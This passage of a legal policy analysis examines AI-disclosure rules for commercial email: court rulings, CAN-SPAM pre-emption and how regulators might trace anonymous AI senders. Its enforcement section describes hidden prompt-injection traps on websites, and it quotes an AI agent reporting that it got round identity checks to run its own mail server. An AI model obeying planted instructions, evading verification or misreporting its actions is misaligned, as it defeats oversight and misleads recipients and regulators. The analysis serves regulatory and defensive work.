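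### Rulings on AI and algorithms in 2025 and 2026

The most helpful ruling for a short AI notice concerns a New York pricing law. The law requires sellers that use personal data to set individual prices to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." In October 2025, federal trial judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and dismissed a retailers' association's First Amendment challenge to the law.

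The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reprints much of the reasoning. Rakoff found the required disclosure necessarily accurate, because the law applies only when an algorithm set the price that way. He reasoned that a seller's use of an algorithm is an uncontroversial fact even if the public debates algorithms, and that sellers remain free to defend the practice. He also held that *Zauderer* covers disclosures that inform consumers, even if the advertisement wasn't misleading without them.

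The retailers argued that the sentence makes algorithms sound dangerous, but Rakoff called that argument speculative. Challengers to an AI notice could offer better evidence, since some experiments found that readers treat an AI label as a sign that a message is false. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, have rejected a literally true warning because its wording misled ordinary readers. "An AI agent wrote and sent this email" would be harder to challenge as misleading than a word like "synthetic" or a warning symbol.

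The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the notice to a cigarette warning on a mere commercial offer. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief on the other side.

California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, has faced more difficulty in court. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* to a law so far removed from misleading advertising and used *Central Hudson* instead. He also warned that xAI might still win on the merits. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes the two decisions as an emerging consensus that AI disclosures are commercial speech.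 That seems right, but the judges disagreed about which commercial-speech test to use, and the choice of test could decide a close case.

According to LawAI, a legal research group, xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer* on appeal to preventing consumer deception in advertising. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law remained in force.

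Even if xAI wins, a required AI notice in sales email might survive a free-speech challenge. The notice would appear in an advertisement and correct a false impression that the advertisement tends to create, so it is much closer to the Ohio lawyer's case than a web page about training data is. However, neither ruling concerned a law that requires an AI system to identify itself.

### Political and personal messages

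Laws that compel noncommercial speech normally face strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court also protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it overturned a $100 fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

The Supreme Court of Virginia applied that principle to bulk email in *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008). Jeremy Jaynes had been sentenced to nine years in prison for sending more than 10,000 advertisements with false routing information to AOL customers on each of three days in July 2003. But Virginia's law banned false routing information in all unsolicited bulk email, not only in advertisements. The court reasoned that a sender who wants to stay anonymous has to falsify that information, because the email protocol requires it. The law would therefore have made it a crime to send the Federalist Papers in bulk, unsolicited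 emails under their original pseudonym, "Publius". The court had upheld the law earlier that year, but on rehearing it struck the law down as overbroad and overturned Jaynes's conviction.

The technical premise is doubtful, since a person can also stay anonymous by opening a free account under a false name. But the case still shows drafters the risk of a broad law, which here couldn't be enforced even against a spammer with no free-speech claim of his own because the legislature hadn't limited it to commercial or fraudulent email.

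An AI notice is less intrusive than Virginia's rule because it doesn't reveal who the operator is. Requiring the operator's name as well would conflict with *McIntyre* and *Jaynes* if the rule covered political or personal email.

The Supreme Court has been more open to disclosure rules for two kinds of non-commercial message, election advertisements and requests for donations. In *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld a rule that election advertisements must name who is responsible for them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule that paid fundraisers must tell donors what share of past gifts had reached the charity, but added that a state may make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. That disclosure is quite close to one identifying the sender as an AI agent, which makes *Riley* the best available support for applying an identification rule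 to agents that ask for donations.

The length of a required label can affect whether a court upholds it, even for political messages. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on satire would have filled the whole screen of the video in the case.

Nothing comparable supports requiring a notice on the thank-you note to Rob Pike, or on an email that only asks a philosopher about embodiment. An American rule should probably exempt such messages. But a sender can't avoid the requirement merely by adding praise to a sales pitch. In a 1989 case about housewares parties in student dormitories, the Supreme Court held that teaching some home economics didn't turn the selling into fully protected speech.

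### Lamo and Calo's objections

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made the best-known case against bot disclosure laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They raise several problems with such laws, though they accept that the laws look harmless at first because they censor nothing and need not require anyone to reveal their identity.

Under a bot-disclosure law, an anonymous writer accused of being an undisclosed bot may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise. People could also use a system for reporting and removing suspected bots to silence others. An early version of California's bot bill would have required social networks to investigate such reports, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

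Lamo and Calo also argue that the laws fit their aims poorly, because a general duty to disclose covers far more than the fraud and election manipulation that legislators cite. They regard bots as a new medium for jokes, art and criticism, some of which works only while the audience is unsure whether a bot wrote it.

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, takes nearly the opposite view in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), arguing that AI systems shouldn't counterfeit humanity and should always indicate who created, controls or owns them. His view puts the reader's interest in knowing above the operator's interest in concealment. Rakoff's ruling supports this for advertising, which the First Amendment protects mainly because such speech is useful to consumers.

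Limiting the rule to commercial messages would arguably remove most of the free-speech difficulty. CAN-SPAM already requires commercial senders to give a postal address, so they have little anonymity to lose, and an art project that sells nothing wouldn't be covered. Regulators can also test a platform by running an agent on it, without asking any writer to prove they are human.

The objection about unmasking does count against one proposal for AI senders, which would make people keep approval records and produce them if challenged. That is a reasonable requirement for a software company but not for an anonymous critic of the local police.

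Some defenders of regulation go further and deny that AI output is speech at all, but it would be unwise to draft a statute on that basis. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But Larkfield's email advertises Larkfield's product, so a court would very likely treat it as Larkfield's speech, whatever software composed it.

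### What CAN-SPAM leaves to the states

CAN-SPAM overrides any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", as the FTC quotes it, except to the extent that the state law prohibits falsity or deception. Congress explained that law-abiding businesses struggled to follow many different state standards. This pre-emption ended the states' "ADV" rules.

According to Smith, states also keep laws that aren't specific to email, such as trespass, contract and tort law, and other laws to the extent that they concern fraud or computer crime.

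Courts differ on how much counts as deception. In 2006 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the exception covers material misrepresentations, not harmless errors in a header. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2009. California's state courts have read the exception more broadly. In 2012 one let a recipient sue over emails from meaningless domain names that nobody could trace to the sender.

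### Three hypothetical state laws

The results for three possible laws differ sharply, although all of them aim at the same emails.

| State law | First Amendment | CAN-SPAM | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commercial email sent by an AI system must begin with an AI label | Probably valid | Overridden | Fails |
| A business using AI to deal with consumers, in any medium, must disclose it where they could think it human | Probably valid | Probably saved, as a law not specific to email | Probably survives |
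| Nobody may falsely claim in a commercial email that a human wrote it | Valid | Saved, as a ban on falsity | Most likely to survive |

A state AI-label requirement would resemble an "ADV" requirement because it would expressly regulate commercial email and apply whether or not anyone was misled. A state could argue that failing to disclose AI authorship is deceptive because readers assume a person wrote the email. But the label would be required even in an email that already made its AI authorship clear, so the law would penalize a missing label even when no one was deceived.

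The chatbot law has a better chance because it treats email like a web chat or a text message. Maine's law is roughly of this type. A judge could still decide that such a law is really an email rule, particularly if the state issued detailed instructions on where the notice must go in an email. Because the law applies only where consumers could be misled, the state could also argue that the exception for deception applies. If the state extended the law beyond business to all AI messages, the law might avoid pre-emption by CAN-SPAM but face the free-speech problem in *Jaynes*.

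The ban on false claims to be human is legally safest because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection and CAN-SPAM lets states prohibit it. The state would still have to show that the lie is material. Luo and colleagues found that purchases fell when a chatbot identified itself, which is good evidence that buyers care whether they are dealing with a human.

But this law covers the fewest emails. It would cover an agent that writes "I drove past your practice this morning", and probably one that invents a salesperson called Sarah. It wouldn't cover a pitch signed "the Larkfield team". It's also unclear whether a real manager deceives anyone by signing an email an agent wrote, since managers have long signed letters their assistants wrote.

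### Federal action against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws more generally, but as of early December 2026 no federal statute did so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the main steps.

In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power. Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can displace a state law by itself,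 so both depend on the courts agreeing that some existing federal law already does.

The part of the order most relevant to AI disclosure told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, and the FCC was to start considering it after the Commerce Department had reviewed those laws. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that the review was late and had left the FCC "in limbo".

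Lawsuits have had more effect. xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker, notice-based law. The department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026), and in October an appeals court temporarily blocked that ban (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Neither law required AI systems to identify themselves in email, but a state that passes such a requirement should expect well-funded opposition.

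Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have narrowed. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), a House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar new state obligations on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable laws and rules for those who deploy or use AI. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed that more protective state laws should stand as well. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January.

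The FRONTIER Act as written probably wouldn't pre-empt a state rule on AI email, because telling a recipient, such as a dental practice, that an AI wrote to it falls outside all three areas. CAN-SPAM is a much bigger obstacle to such a rule than anything the administration has done.

### Drafting around both limits

The rule should cover messages that sell something and put donation requests in a separate section, so that a court could strike that section and leave the rest. The required wording should be short and purely factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more wary of disclosures that undercut a company's own message than of those that describe how a product works. The full Larkfield disclosure undercuts the company's message by stating that Larkfield "has told the agent to persuade you". "This agent is selling booking software" states the purpose neutrally. The law should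 also create separate duties to disclose the AI, name the operator and state the purpose, since the AI disclosure is the easiest to defend.

A state should base its rule on deception and avoid mentioning email. It could forbid businesses to use an AI system, in any medium, to write about something that matters to a purchase in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think a human was writing. A clear AI notice at the start of the message could be a complete defence. Most platforms would add the notice to be safe, so the state would get much of the benefit of a label without requiring one. However, the wording would vary between platforms, and filters would have to recognise each version.

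Only Congress can require a uniform AI label for commercial email. It could do so with a short amendment to CAN-SPAM, which already requires senders to identify advertisements. The FTC probably can't require the label by regulation under the current act, because Congress barred the agency from using the advertisement requirement to mandate specific words or labels, or to dictate where in the message they go.

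## Enforcement against offshore and anonymous senders

If a rule survives a court challenge, regulators still have to enforce it against particular senders. A sender pays a penalty for a missing AI disclosure only if the regulator notices the message, proves that an AI system sent it, identifies the sender, serves legal papers, wins the case and collects the money.

### Penalties against known companies

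Regulators often complete all six steps when the sender is an established company. In April 2026 Latitude Finance, an Australian lender, paid A$3.96 million for more than 2.7 million breaches of the country's spam laws. *Latitude Finance pays $3.96m for more spam breaches* (2026), published by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, reports that over 2.3 million marketing messages lacked accurate contact information, and that 344,416 of those also had no working way to unsubscribe. The case is a close precedent for an AI disclosure rule because in most of the breaches the company left out required information.

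The regulator learned of Latitude's new breaches from compliance reports the company had to file after paying A$1.55 million for similar breaches in 2022. This meant the regulator didn't have to trace Latitude or wait for complaints. A rule for AI senders could require the same reports from any platform that has omitted disclosures before. But Latitude's first penalty didn't stop it from breaking the law again, and the second came to less than A$1.50 per breach.

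TAB, an Australian betting company, paid more than A$2.7 million in July 2026 for several kinds of violation. ACMA's *TAB pays $2.7m for telemarketing and spam breaches* reports nearly 4,000 phone calls in which the company didn't properly identify itself, the purpose of the call, or both. A full AI disclosure would also have to identify the sender and the purpose of the message.

In August 2024, the US FTC announced its largest CAN-SPAM penalty. Verkada, a security camera company, agreed to pay $2.95 million over allegations that it had flooded potential customers with commercial email. Canadian settlements have been smaller. Hudson's Bay Company, a retailer, agreed to pay C$120,000, according to the CRTC's *Undertaking*. Pizza Hut Canada agreed to pay C$500,000 over missing consent, missing unsubscribe links and ignored opt-outs, according to Alaa's *Pizza Hut Canada Pays CA$500,000 to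 Settle CASL Spam Case*.

### What a complaint can reveal

Suppose somebody rents a server abroad and uses it to run an agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agent emails 10,000 dental practices about booking software, signing every email "Sarah" and never mentioning AI.

Some of the practices may complain about an unwanted sales email, but they can't see that a disclosure is missing. In Canada's complaint figures for October 2025 to March 2026, 93% of complaints cited lack of consent and 48% cited a problem with the sender's identification (people could choose several reasons). Complaints like these can lead a regulator to a sender, but somebody still has to suspect that "Sarah" is an AI agent.

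Few complaints lead to penalties. The CRTC's *Enforcing Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2025) lists 152,603 complaints to Canada's Spam Reporting Centre over six months, and its 2026 report of the same name lists 189,908 over the next six. Over the whole year, the CRTC sent 134 warning or information letters, including 80 to web-hosting companies whose servers a botnet had infected. It issued one notice of violation, with a penalty of C$50,000, for buying stolen passwords and using them to redirect other people's email, not for ordinary advertising.

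These figures somewhat understate what the regulator does. Thousands of people may complain about one mailing, and a company can settle without a notice of violation. The CRTC also issued 249 formal demands for information during the year, some of which may lead to later cases. It has said it intends to take stronger measures now that businesses have had more than ten years to learn the law.

### Why a detector isn't enough

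Detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is AI-generated, are the obvious way to prove that an AI wrote the emails, but some are much less accurate than their sellers claim. In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order against a company that had advertised 98% accuracy, although independent testing had found 53%, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. Guessing would score 50% on a test in which half the texts were AI-written.

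A good detector can also give misleading results. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 messages that carry no disclosure, using a detector that catches 90% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones.

| | If 40% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written messages | 4,000 | 200 |
| AI-written messages flagged | 3,600 | 180 |
| Human-written messages flagged | 120 | 196 |
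| Share of flags that are correct | 97% | 48% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but in the second, most of the messages it flags were written by people. An American regulator in a civil case generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A flag alone would not meet that standard if AI wrote less than about 2.2% of the unlabelled messages. For 95% of the flags to be correct, AI would have to have written about 30% of the unlabelled messages.

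Any estimate of how much spam AI writes has a similar problem, because researchers usually can't ask the senders and have to rely on a detector themselves. In the second column it flags 376 messages, or 3.8%, nearly twice the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates:

(3.76% flagged − 2% false alarms) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 2%

But the error rates may change whenever a new model appears or senders start editing the text, so an estimate for one year's spam may not hold for the next. An estimate for all spam is also the wrong one for judging an unlabelled sales email, since the share may be quite different among such emails.

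A detector's flags become less reliable as more senders obey the rule. If platforms label 95% of the AI messages in the first column, 200 unlabelled AI messages remain alongside the same 6,000 human ones. The detector then flags 180 of the AI messages and 120 of the human ones, so 60% of its flags are correct, down from 97%. A regulator that relied on the detector at first would need better evidence as compliance rose.

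Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not always show whether an email broke the rule. If the rule exempts an email when a person chose the recipient and read the text, a publicist who chooses the recipient and checks a chatbot's draft complies with it. An AI agent that picks 10,000 strangers and sends them a paragraph its operator wrote breaks the rule, but the detector should find no AI-written text in those emails.

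### Better evidence that an AI sent the message

Platform logs are the best evidence because they can show the operator's instructions, how the agent found each address, and whether a person approved the email before it went out. A regulator can also compare the logs with the sender's approval records, which makes it harder for the platform or the sender to falsely claim that a person reviewed the email.

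A regulator without logs can look for signs of AI in the pattern of messages. An account that sends 10,000 emails in a day sends one every 8.6 seconds around the clock. Ordinary mailing software can do that with a template, but if every email discusses a different practice's website, no single person could have written them all. The regulator could also reply to "Sarah" from 50 test accounts at once and see whether each gets a detailed response within a minute. A company with a large sales team might respond that quickly too, so the regulator should give it a chance to produce its staff records.

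A regulator could also set a trap for software that reads websites. One of the two agent emails that Schneier reprints describes such traps on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. The agent wrote that it had found 257 sites with application forms, eight of which included an instruction for bots. One told any bot to ignore the other questions and give the answer to 24+24. Another hid its instruction in invisible characters.

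The contact page of a fictitious dental practice could contain a similar invisible instruction to mention a particular word. An email that used the word would be good evidence that someone gave the page to an AI system. It wouldn't prove that nobody reviewed the email, though a careful reviewer would probably wonder why the word was there. The agent, which had recognised these traps itself, warned that they catch only naive models.

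### Looking for the person behind the server

Under the old state label laws, cases often failed once investigators had to find the sender. The FTC contacted the attorneys general of all 20 states that had passed such laws. Only California had won a case under its general spam law. The court ordered a civil penalty of $2 million, but the complaint alleged violations of nearly every part of the law, so the missing labels were only one reason for the penalty. Missouri filed two cases and couldn't serve the defendants in either.

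This is weaker evidence against the label laws than it seems, because several states, including Texas and Illinois, said CAN-SPAM had overridden their laws before they could file a case. But the attorneys general also said their main difficulty was identifying and locating spammers, and keeping the laws in force longer wouldn't have solved that.

Other investigators also had trouble identifying spammers. Virginia's attorney general needed four months, several subpoenas and a search warrant to gather enough information for one case, according to the FTC. When Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo! and Earthlink announced six lawsuits against 225 alleged spammers, they could name only nine. They sued the rest as "John Does", hoping to identify them through court orders. In earlier suits of this kind, internet providers had needed up to ten subpoenas to identify the spammer.

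An AI agent can arrange some of the same anonymity for itself. The other email Schneier reprints was signed Tenner and came from the agent that had a day to more than double its money. Tenner wrote that it had set up its own mail server without a domain name, a payment card or a phone number. "Identity verification blocked me zero times in twenty hours," it reported. It listed other obstacles, such as puzzles meant to keep out bots, rules against new accounts and slow payment services. Mail servers accepted six of its seven outgoing messages.

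This is the agent's own account, and an AI system can misreport what it did. The email did reach Schneier, but the agent that studied Lemmy wrote that most mail providers wouldn't accept email from its server and that it had to send its message through another company. Self-hosting therefore doesn't guarantee delivery, and an agent that has to use someone else's mail service leaves another set of records.

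Tenner's operator may also be easier to find than Tenner suggests. The agent described itself as a Claude instance with a rented server and a limited budget for model use. If that is true, the server company and the model provider probably have accounts that lead to a paying customer. They may have checked that customer's identity even though nobody checked the agent's.

Records kept by domain registrars, the companies that sell domain names, are less reliable. The FTC complained in 2005 that spammers gave registrars false details and that registrars did too little to verify them. Canada's regulator now warns registrars that they can be liable if they help someone send phishing messages, knowingly or through negligence. But better registrar records wouldn't have helped identify Tenner's operator, because the agent used a free service that turns a server's numerical address into a usable email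 domain.

When investigators cannot trace spammers through their emails, they can follow the payments, as Lessig expected bounty hunters to do. But according to the FTC, spammers often used stolen cards, offshore banks and unusual payment methods to prevent this.

### Serving papers and getting help abroad

A court usually will not hear a case until the defendant has been served, meaning formally given the legal papers. A foreign agency can make it much easier to serve a defendant abroad. In 2004 the FTC sued Global Web Promotions over diet and health claims in spam sent to Americans. The defendants were in Australia, and the FTC says an Australian agency supplied information and helped serve them. It credits this help to a cooperation agreement with Australian agencies.

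Such agreements cover only some countries, and they don't oblige anyone to act. The FTC describes two of its early agreements as "best efforts" arrangements. Canada's regulator has agreements with agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. A sender who rents a server in a country without such an agreement may face no local investigation. By 2008, more than 90% of the spam reaching Japan came from foreign machines.

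In 2005 the FTC described several legal obstacles that informal cooperation couldn't remove:

- It couldn't compel a foreign registrar or internet company to disclose a customer's identity.
- It couldn't share certain information from its investigations with foreign agencies, so some of them wouldn't share theirs.
- It couldn't require companies that received its demands for information to keep them secret, so a suspect might learn of the case and move money abroad.

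Congress responded with the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which confirms that the FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive conduct abroad if it causes reasonably foreseeable harm in the United States or involves important conduct there. The act also lets the FTC share confidential files with foreign agencies, gather evidence for them and better protect the confidentiality of investigations. But it doesn't let the FTC force a registrar in an uncooperative country to answer.

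The FTC (2023) reported that by October 2023 it had shared confidential information 175 times, with 43 agencies in 20 countries, and had issued more than 140 demands for information on behalf of foreign agencies. These figures cover only the help the FTC gave, but they suggest that the act solved the problem of reciprocity, because the FTC can now offer help in return.

The agency also counted at least 145 enforcement actions with a cross-border element since the act passed. Over roughly the same period, Americans reported 1.14 million cases of cross-border fraud, or nearly 7,900 for every action. That ratio isn't a success rate, because one action can stop a scheme that harmed thousands of people. Most of the actions involved more serious conduct than leaving an AI notice out of an email. A foreign agency with limited staff would probably help with an investment fraud before a disclosure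 case, particularly if its own country doesn't require the disclosure. EU agencies have more reason to help, since Article 50 requires many of the same notices.

The SAFE WEB Act expires on 30 September 2027. The U.S. Congress extended it in 2020 and doesn't appear to have done so since. The FTC has asked Congress to make it permanent. If the act lapses, the FTC would lose most of its ability to enforce an AI disclosure rule abroad, possibly within months of the rule taking effect. Congress could renew the act in the same bill that creates the rule.

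### Winning and collecting

Once a regulator has served an anonymous spammer, winning the case may be the easiest step, because a defendant who never appears can lose by default. The FTC won a default judgment of $15.15 million against the main operator of a global spam network, with substantial help from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, according to Dark Reading's *FTC Report Says SAFE WEB Act Is Working*. But a defendant who ignores the court is unlikely to pay voluntarily, so the regulator may collect much less than the court awards.

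By 2019, American regulators had collected only a small share of their robocall penalties. The FCC had collected $6,790 of $208 million in fines, or about 0.003%, according to Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019). Since 2004, the FTC had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion in penalties and consumer compensation, or about 8%.

The FCC collected so little partly because it can't enforce its own fines and has to pass unpaid ones to the Justice Department, as Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It’s collected $6,790* explains. Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues* adds that companies that can pay often settle, so the remaining fines fall mostly on defendants who can't or won't pay. The 2019 figures therefore understate what a regulator can collect from callers in general,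 but those defendants are the right comparison for an anonymous sender abroad.

Even defendants who settle may have little money. In one early CAN-SPAM case, the FTC agreed to a judgment of $230,000 but suspended all but $20,000 because the defendants couldn't pay. Another American spammer had forwarded the proceeds to Latvia, used a Swedish contact address, and left a server trail that led abroad. The FTC could still reach him because he lived in the United States, and he eventually agreed to pay $485,000.

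### The expected cost of breaking the rule

A case has to pass every step, so moderate chances of success at each one multiply into a very small chance overall. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and each is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. Both senders have the same chance of being noticed, so the difference between their overall chances comes only from the later steps.

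| Step | Anonymous sender abroad | Cases left out of 10,000 | Known domestic platform | Cases left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Prove AI sent it | 50% | 500 | 90% | 900 |
| Identify the sender | 30% | 150 | 100% | 900 |
| Serve papers | 50% | 75 | 100% | 900 |
| Win | 80% | 60 | 90% | 810 |
| Collect | 30% | 18 | 95% | 770 |

For the anonymous sender, the calculation is:

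0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0018, or 0.18%

A $50,000 fine therefore has an expected cost of $90 for this sender and about $3,850 for the known platform. If disclosure would cost either of them $3,000 in sales, as in the earlier model of labelling, only the platform has a financial reason to comply.

The 30% chance of collecting is probably too high. At 8%, the FTC's collection rate for robocalls, the anonymous sender's expected cost falls to $24. Under the original assumptions, a sender who runs 100 such campaigns has about a 16% chance of paying at least one fine, but also keeps the extra sales from all 100.

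Better monitoring alone wouldn't change the result. If the regulator noticed every violation, the expected cost would rise to only $900. If it also identified every sender, the cost would reach $3,000, equal to the lost sales. Raising the fine could in theory have the same effect, but the fine would have to be nearly $1.7 million, and few anonymous senders could pay that.

Suing a spammer can also be expensive. One internet provider told the FTC in 2004 that a case could cost $100,000 or less if the spammer was easy to identify, and more than $2 million if the defendant fought hard. A regulator may reasonably spend more than it recovers to deter other senders, but the deterrent is weak if those senders know they are much harder to find than the one who paid.

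### What open-weight models and self-hosting change

Using an open-weight model and hosting an agent independently each remove a different set of records.

| Setup | Records that another company may hold |
|---|---|
| Agent on a platform, with a commercial model | Platform logs and model usage |
| Agent on a platform, with an open-weight model | Platform logs |
| Self-hosted agent, with a commercial model | Model usage, and the server or internet account |
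| Self-hosted agent, with an open-weight model | The server or internet account |

Proof is hardest for the combination in the last row, because the only full record of what the agent did may be on a computer that the operator controls and can erase. A regulator could try to seize the computer, but would usually have to identify the operator first. Without the record, the regulator would have to rely on timing, traps and test conversations to show that the emails came from an AI system.

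Identifying senders also becomes harder, though some are still easy to trace. Someone who runs an agent at home has an account with an internet provider, which normally knows the customer's name and address. A server rented abroad under a false name and paid for in cryptocurrency leaves much less evidence of who the sender is. The choice of model or hosting doesn't make it harder to serve a person whose address the regulator knows, or to win a default judgment against one who doesn't appear in court. Collecting a penalty depends mainly on where the sender's money is. A software company that hosts its own agents in Ohio is as easy to fine as any other business there.

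Under CAN-SPAM, the FTC can pursue the seller, as in the cases over sexually explicit email, even if it can't identify whoever sent the message. If the emails to the 10,000 dental practices advertise a real company such as Larkfield Software, the regulator can ask Larkfield whom it paid and check its contracts for instructions about disclosure. The regulator would still need evidence that Larkfield hired or induced the sender, because otherwise a competitor could get Larkfield fined by sending undisclosed AI emails in its name.

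## Duties on mail providers, agent platforms and model developers

A mail provider can refuse an email without knowing who sent it. An agent platform can add a disclosure before an email leaves, and a model developer can train its model not to claim to be human. None of these measures requires anyone to trace or sue the sender, the stage at which many cases against spammers failed. But they give private companies more control over who can write to whom.

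### What the large mail providers require

In 2004 the FTC called for email authentication before any do-not-email registry. The largest mail providers later made authentication compulsory for bulk senders themselves. Google and Yahoo began enforcing it in February 2024, and Microsoft in May 2025. All three require SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it names.

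The table draws on Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | A domain that sends about 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal accounts | No published number | A domain that sends 5,000 messages or more to consumer accounts |
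| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing, honoured within 48 hours | One click for marketing, honoured within two days | Not part of this rule |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.1%, and never as high as 0.3% | Below 0.3% | Not part of this rule |

Egressif, an email company, reports that Yahoo refuses to publish its threshold. Microsoft's support page gives the penalty as rejection, but its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes sending mail to the junk folder first and possibly rejecting it later.

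Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the bulk-sender threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. An agent platform that gives every agent an address at the platform's domain, as iLands does, could therefore become a bulk sender even if each agent sends very little.

The complaint limit may be the strictest of these rules for AI outreach. If a platform's agents send 100,000 emails a day to Gmail inboxes, 300 spam reports are enough to reach the 0.3% limit. That could hurt delivery for every agent on the platform, so the platform has a reason to restrain the worst ones even if no regulator is watching.

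Google's *Email sender guidelines* make companies that send mail for clients responsible for how those clients use the service, and advise them to immediately remove any client who sends spam. The guidelines also forbid display names meant to deceive the recipient. That rule could cover an AI agent called "Sarah", although Google's examples are of other tricks, such as names that make a message look like a reply.

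Google enforces its authentication rules more strictly than its one-click unsubscribe rule. Gmail may reject or delay mail that fails authentication, or send it to spam, and it stepped up enforcement in November 2025. But it doesn't reject a promotional email merely because one-click unsubscribe is missing, and the sender only loses access to Google's help with delivery problems.

### What the bulk-sender rules changed

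Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's claim that its requirements cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut the number of unauthenticated messages users received by 75%. These falls are partly automatic, because a provider that refuses unauthenticated mail will deliver less of it.

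Changes in senders' behaviour are better evidence. Google counted 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains adopting authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5% of 12 million domains, so adoption is still far from complete.

The effect on unwanted mail is much less clear. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits new security features in general. Authentication can't show whether a sender is honest. The security company Darktrace examined 17.8 million phishing emails, and 62% passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Mail from a hijacked account also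 passes, because it is sent through the real owner's authorised servers.

The operator of an AI sender can also avoid the rules by splitting its mail across several domains. Ten domains that each send 4,000 emails a day could reach 40,000 Gmail users without any one domain becoming a bulk sender. Google limits sudden increases in volume, so the operator would have to increase each domain's volume gradually, but this mostly just takes time.

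The Gmail rules also don't apply to messages sent to Google Workspace, the company's service for organisations such as dental practices and universities. Workspace users still have spam filters, but the rules probably don't cover many of the professional addresses that AI agents look for.

Another weakness of one-click unsubscribe is that Google only requires it to remove the recipient from one mailing list. If a platform treated each agent as a separate list, it could comply and still make Jeff Sebo unsubscribe from 40 agents one at a time.

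### Lost mail and private control

Authentication can block legitimate forwarded mail. If a university forwards a graduate's mail to Outlook.com, the message arrives from a server that the original sender never authorised, so SPF may fail. Changes made during forwarding can also break the DKIM signature.

A commenter on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, the post announcing the company's rules, complained that trusted companies could no longer reach their customers. Another comment describes a ticket seller's verification email that never reached a forwarded address. Its writer blamed the new rules but hadn't confirmed the cause. Neither comment shows how common the problem is.

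Private rules can also be stricter than the law. CAN-SPAM allows a company to email strangers until they opt out, but Google tells senders not to email people who haven't signed up. A start-up can obey American law and still have its sales emails sent to the junk folder. Legislators could require large providers to explain refusals and consider appeals, which would limit their power over senders without forcing them to deliver spam.

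### Marking senders who haven't registered

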